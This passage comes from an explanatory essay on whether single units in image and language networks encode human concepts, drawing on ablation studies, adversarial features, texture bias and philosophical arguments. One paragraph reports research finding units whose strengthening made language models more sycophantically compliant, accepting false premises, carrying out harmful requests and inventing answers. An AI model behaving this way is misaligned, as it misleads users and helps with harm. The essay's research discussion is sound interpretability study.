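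They also changed units in an image generator, a network that produces pictures instead of classifying them, so the effects were visible in the output. Switching off units associated with trees removed trees from pictures of churches. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge, 2024) describes an earlier version of this experiment, in which the trees became sparser as the researchers switched off more units. Switching on units associated with doors added doors only where they made sense, such as in a wall, and had little effect in the sky.

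This is much better evidence for meaningful units than Freiesleben had from the 2018 study. It is also evidence about groups of units, because none of the four ski-resort units stood for ski resorts, and about 20 units had to be removed to bring accuracy close to guessing.

### How both sets of results can be true

Averaging explains part of the apparent conflict. Suppose a network has 1,000 equally common classes, and removing one unit cuts its accuracy on a single class from 80 to 30 per cent. Its overall accuracy then falls by 50/1,000, or 0.05 percentage points, which would probably look negligible in a study of overall accuracy. The overall drop can be even smaller if gains in other classes offset the loss, as Leavitt and Morcos report often happened in the 2018 ablation study. They also note that the damaged class was not always the one for which the unit was selective, which suggests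 that a unit's selectivity is a poor guide to its function.

Redundancy explains much of the rest. Suppose two units each have an activation of 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else, and the network outputs "dog" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Removing one unit lowers the sum for a dog from 2 to 1, which is still above the threshold, so the output doesn't change. If both are removed, the network never outputs "dog". Someone who tested one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters. Amjad and colleagues (2018), whom Leavitt and Morcos cite, found that selectivity made no difference when they removed single units but seemed to help when they removed many together.

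A network can also develop redundancy after it loses units. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) identified the units most associated with a concept by comparing their average activations for words with and without that concept. When researchers removed these units and trained the model further, the model recovered the concept using other units.

Removing a unit tests whether the network depends on it, while forcing it on tests whether the unit is enough to produce an effect. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI found a unit that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, in a model trained only to predict the next character. Fixing the unit's value made the model write positive or negative reviews. But a later study found that removing the same unit had equivocal effects, presumably because other units also carried information about sentiment.

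### Interventions on language models since 2025

Recent causal tests have mostly changed small groups of units. Transluce found groups that handle single steps in answering a question, such as getting from a city to its state. These groups come close to meeting Freiesleben's second condition, because changing them could change the model's answer. But each group contains a handful of units, and it handles a step in reasoning rather than a kind of object.

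*H-Neurons*, a paper from December 2025, shows how an intervention can correct a label based on a probe. It found that the activity of fewer than one in a thousand units was enough to predict that a language model was about to make something up. Someone using only a probe would call these "hallucination units". But strengthening them made the models more compliant in general, and more willing to accept a false premise or carry out a harmful request. The units seem to affect how readily the model goes along with the user, and inventing an answer is one result of that.

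A large effect from disabling a unit does not show that the network uses it as a concept either. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports that disabling a handful of units could stop a model with 72 billion parameters from producing sensible text. The model depends on these units, but Freiesleben's second condition requires the damage to be specific to the concept. For example, a model without its unit for years should get years wrong but still handle the days of the week.

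The view that single neurons encode human concepts is still widespread in applied work. *Ensuring medical AI safety*, also from 2025, calls it "a common assumption" about robust networks, especially in layers near the output.

### What a "dog" unit may be tracking

Even if a unit fires for dogs and removing it makes the network worse at recognising them, the unit might be detecting something else that dogs usually have or that usually accompanies them.

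*Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) revisits a well-known case in the Pascal VOC 2007 dataset. Some of its horse photographs carried a watermark, and classifiers trained on the dataset learned to use the watermark as evidence of a horse. The analysis found that the classifier relied on the watermark in one photograph and on the rider in another. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious cues.

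Andrew Ilyas and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks also use faint patterns that mean nothing to people. They chose a random class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph, altered the photograph very slightly so that a trained network put it in that class, and labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat", and about nine labels in ten looked wrong. A new network trained only on these pictures still classified 63 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures was unrelated to their labels, so the new network must have learned from the faint patterns. Those patterns therefore also occur in ordinary photographs and help to identify their class.

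This is a problem for nearly every test that uses ordinary photographs to study a unit. A unit that detected the faint pattern typical of dogs could have high precision and recall for dogs, and removing it would damage the network's recognition of dogs in particular. It would meet both of Freiesleben's conditions for a dog unit. Someone would have to alter a picture to find that the unit responds to the pattern even when there is no dog.

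A more ordinary possibility is that the unit responds to texture. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. The figure was 31 per cent for GoogLeNet, the network with the curve and dog-head detectors, and 22 per cent for ResNet-50. The dog-head unit in GoogLeNet that also responded to a furry-looking spoon fits this result rather well.

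*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) still says that image networks rely mostly on superficial features such as textures or patterns. This is out of date as a general claim about current networks. In 2023 Google reported that a very large vision transformer, ViT-22B, classified 87 per cent of such pictures by shape. Tom Burgert and colleagues (2025) also dispute the original conclusion for convolutional networks. They removed one kind of information at a time instead of putting two in conflict, and found that these networks depended mainly on local shape. Local shape is still not what a person means by a dog, since a picture with a snout and a paw in the wrong places would contain plenty of it.

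All these tests measure a network's final answer. A network that labels an image "elephant" may well contain units that detect the outline of a cat but have less influence on the answer than other units. To find out what one unit responds to, researchers have to vary shape, texture and background separately and record that unit's activation, much as the group studying curve detectors did when they changed the colour and size of their drawings.

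### Boge's functional concept proxies

Boge suggests a middle position, that networks develop stand-ins for concepts. Something in a network is a *functional concept proxy*, relative to a set of tasks, if it plays the same causal roles in those tasks as a concept would, but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. His main example is the tree units in the image generator, which do what the concept of a tree would do for someone asked to draw a church with trees around it.

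Boge doubts that these units amount to a concept, because concepts combine with one another and can acquire new connections. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat can apply two concepts to one animal and use each of them elsewhere. He points out that the generator also had units that produced greyish-violet smudges in its pictures. The researchers removed the smudges by switching those units off, not by teaching the network that smudges do not belong in bedrooms. No person would learn to connect beds with smudges, so he thinks the network had learned only which patterns of pixels go together. More generally, people's ability to interpret a unit in terms of a concept does not show that the network has the concept.

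Boge's definition may be too broad. It implies that an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for a person, and Boge accepts this. He says the door differs from a network because an engineer put its proxy there, while networks develop their own.

A better reply to Boge is that people's concepts also fail outside familiar tasks. Most people can use the concept of a fish correctly at a market and still mistake whales for fish. If failure in some task is enough to make something a proxy, then many human concepts are proxies, and the distinction between proxies and concepts is one of degree. It is also unclear whether the smudges count against the tree units, which are different parts of the network. Boge's point about new connections is stronger, because a finished network's weights are fixed. But when engineers adapt an old network to a new task, the new output layer gives the old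 units new connections, and those units are often useful for the new task.

### Ramsey's firing pin

The philosopher William Ramsey raises a more basic objection in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007). Many theories treat a state as a representation because it responds reliably to something and then causes suitable behaviour. Ramsey replies that a gun's firing pin does this too. It moves whenever somebody pulls the trigger, and it makes the gun go off, but nobody needs to say that it represents the trigger. He argues that anyone who calls such a state a representation must explain what it does *as* a representation, beyond being a link in a chain of causes. A unit that fires for dogs and raises the score for "dog" may also be only a link in such a chain.

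This applies to both Freiesleben's conditions and Wilczek's account. A gun's firing pin is active whenever somebody pulls the trigger, and without it the trigger has no effect.

The traditional reply comes from another philosopher, Fred Dretske, who held that a state represents something if learning gave it its role because of what it indicates. Training does seem to work this way. If a unit tends to be active when the input shows a dog, increasing its outgoing weight to "dog" reduces the error, so training increases that weight. Ramsey answers that a state whose response to something makes it useful is not necessarily a representation of it. The gunmaker also put the pin where it is because it responds to the trigger, yet the pin does not represent the trigger.

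How later layers use a unit seems to matter more than how the unit arose. The effect of the door units in the image generator depended on whether the picture had a wall to put a door in. The snow unit counts towards "ski resort" along with other evidence, and it can count towards other snowy scenes too. Ramsey could fairly object that a safety catch also makes the effect of a firing pin depend on circumstances, which suggests there is no sharp line between units that represent something and units that don't. But the more a network weighs a unit's signal against other evidence, and the more purposes it uses the signal for, the more it helps to explain the network's answers by saying that the unit represents something.

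### From firing to creating a concept

Wilczek's inference from firing on a pattern to creating a concept holds only under two further conditions. First, the patterns that make the unit fire must have something in common besides making it fire, even in pictures that separate the supposed concept from what usually accompanies it. Second, later layers must use the unit's activation as evidence of that common feature, so that changing the activation changes the network's answers as we would expect if the unit represented the concept.

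Of the vision units described so far, the curve detectors in InceptionV1 come closest to being used as concepts. Tests with drawings separated their response to curves from any response to clocks and other common objects that contain curves, and units in the next layer use the detectors to find circles and spirals. There is good evidence that the network uses the ski-resort units, but less evidence that they detect exactly "snow". The Monarch butterfly unit fails the first requirement, at least under that name.

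Wilczek's wording also places the whole concept in the unit's incoming weights, since these determine when it fires. But the hypothetical dog unit fired just as reliably with outgoing weights of zero, so training must set those weights too before the rest of the network can use the firing as a sign of a dog.
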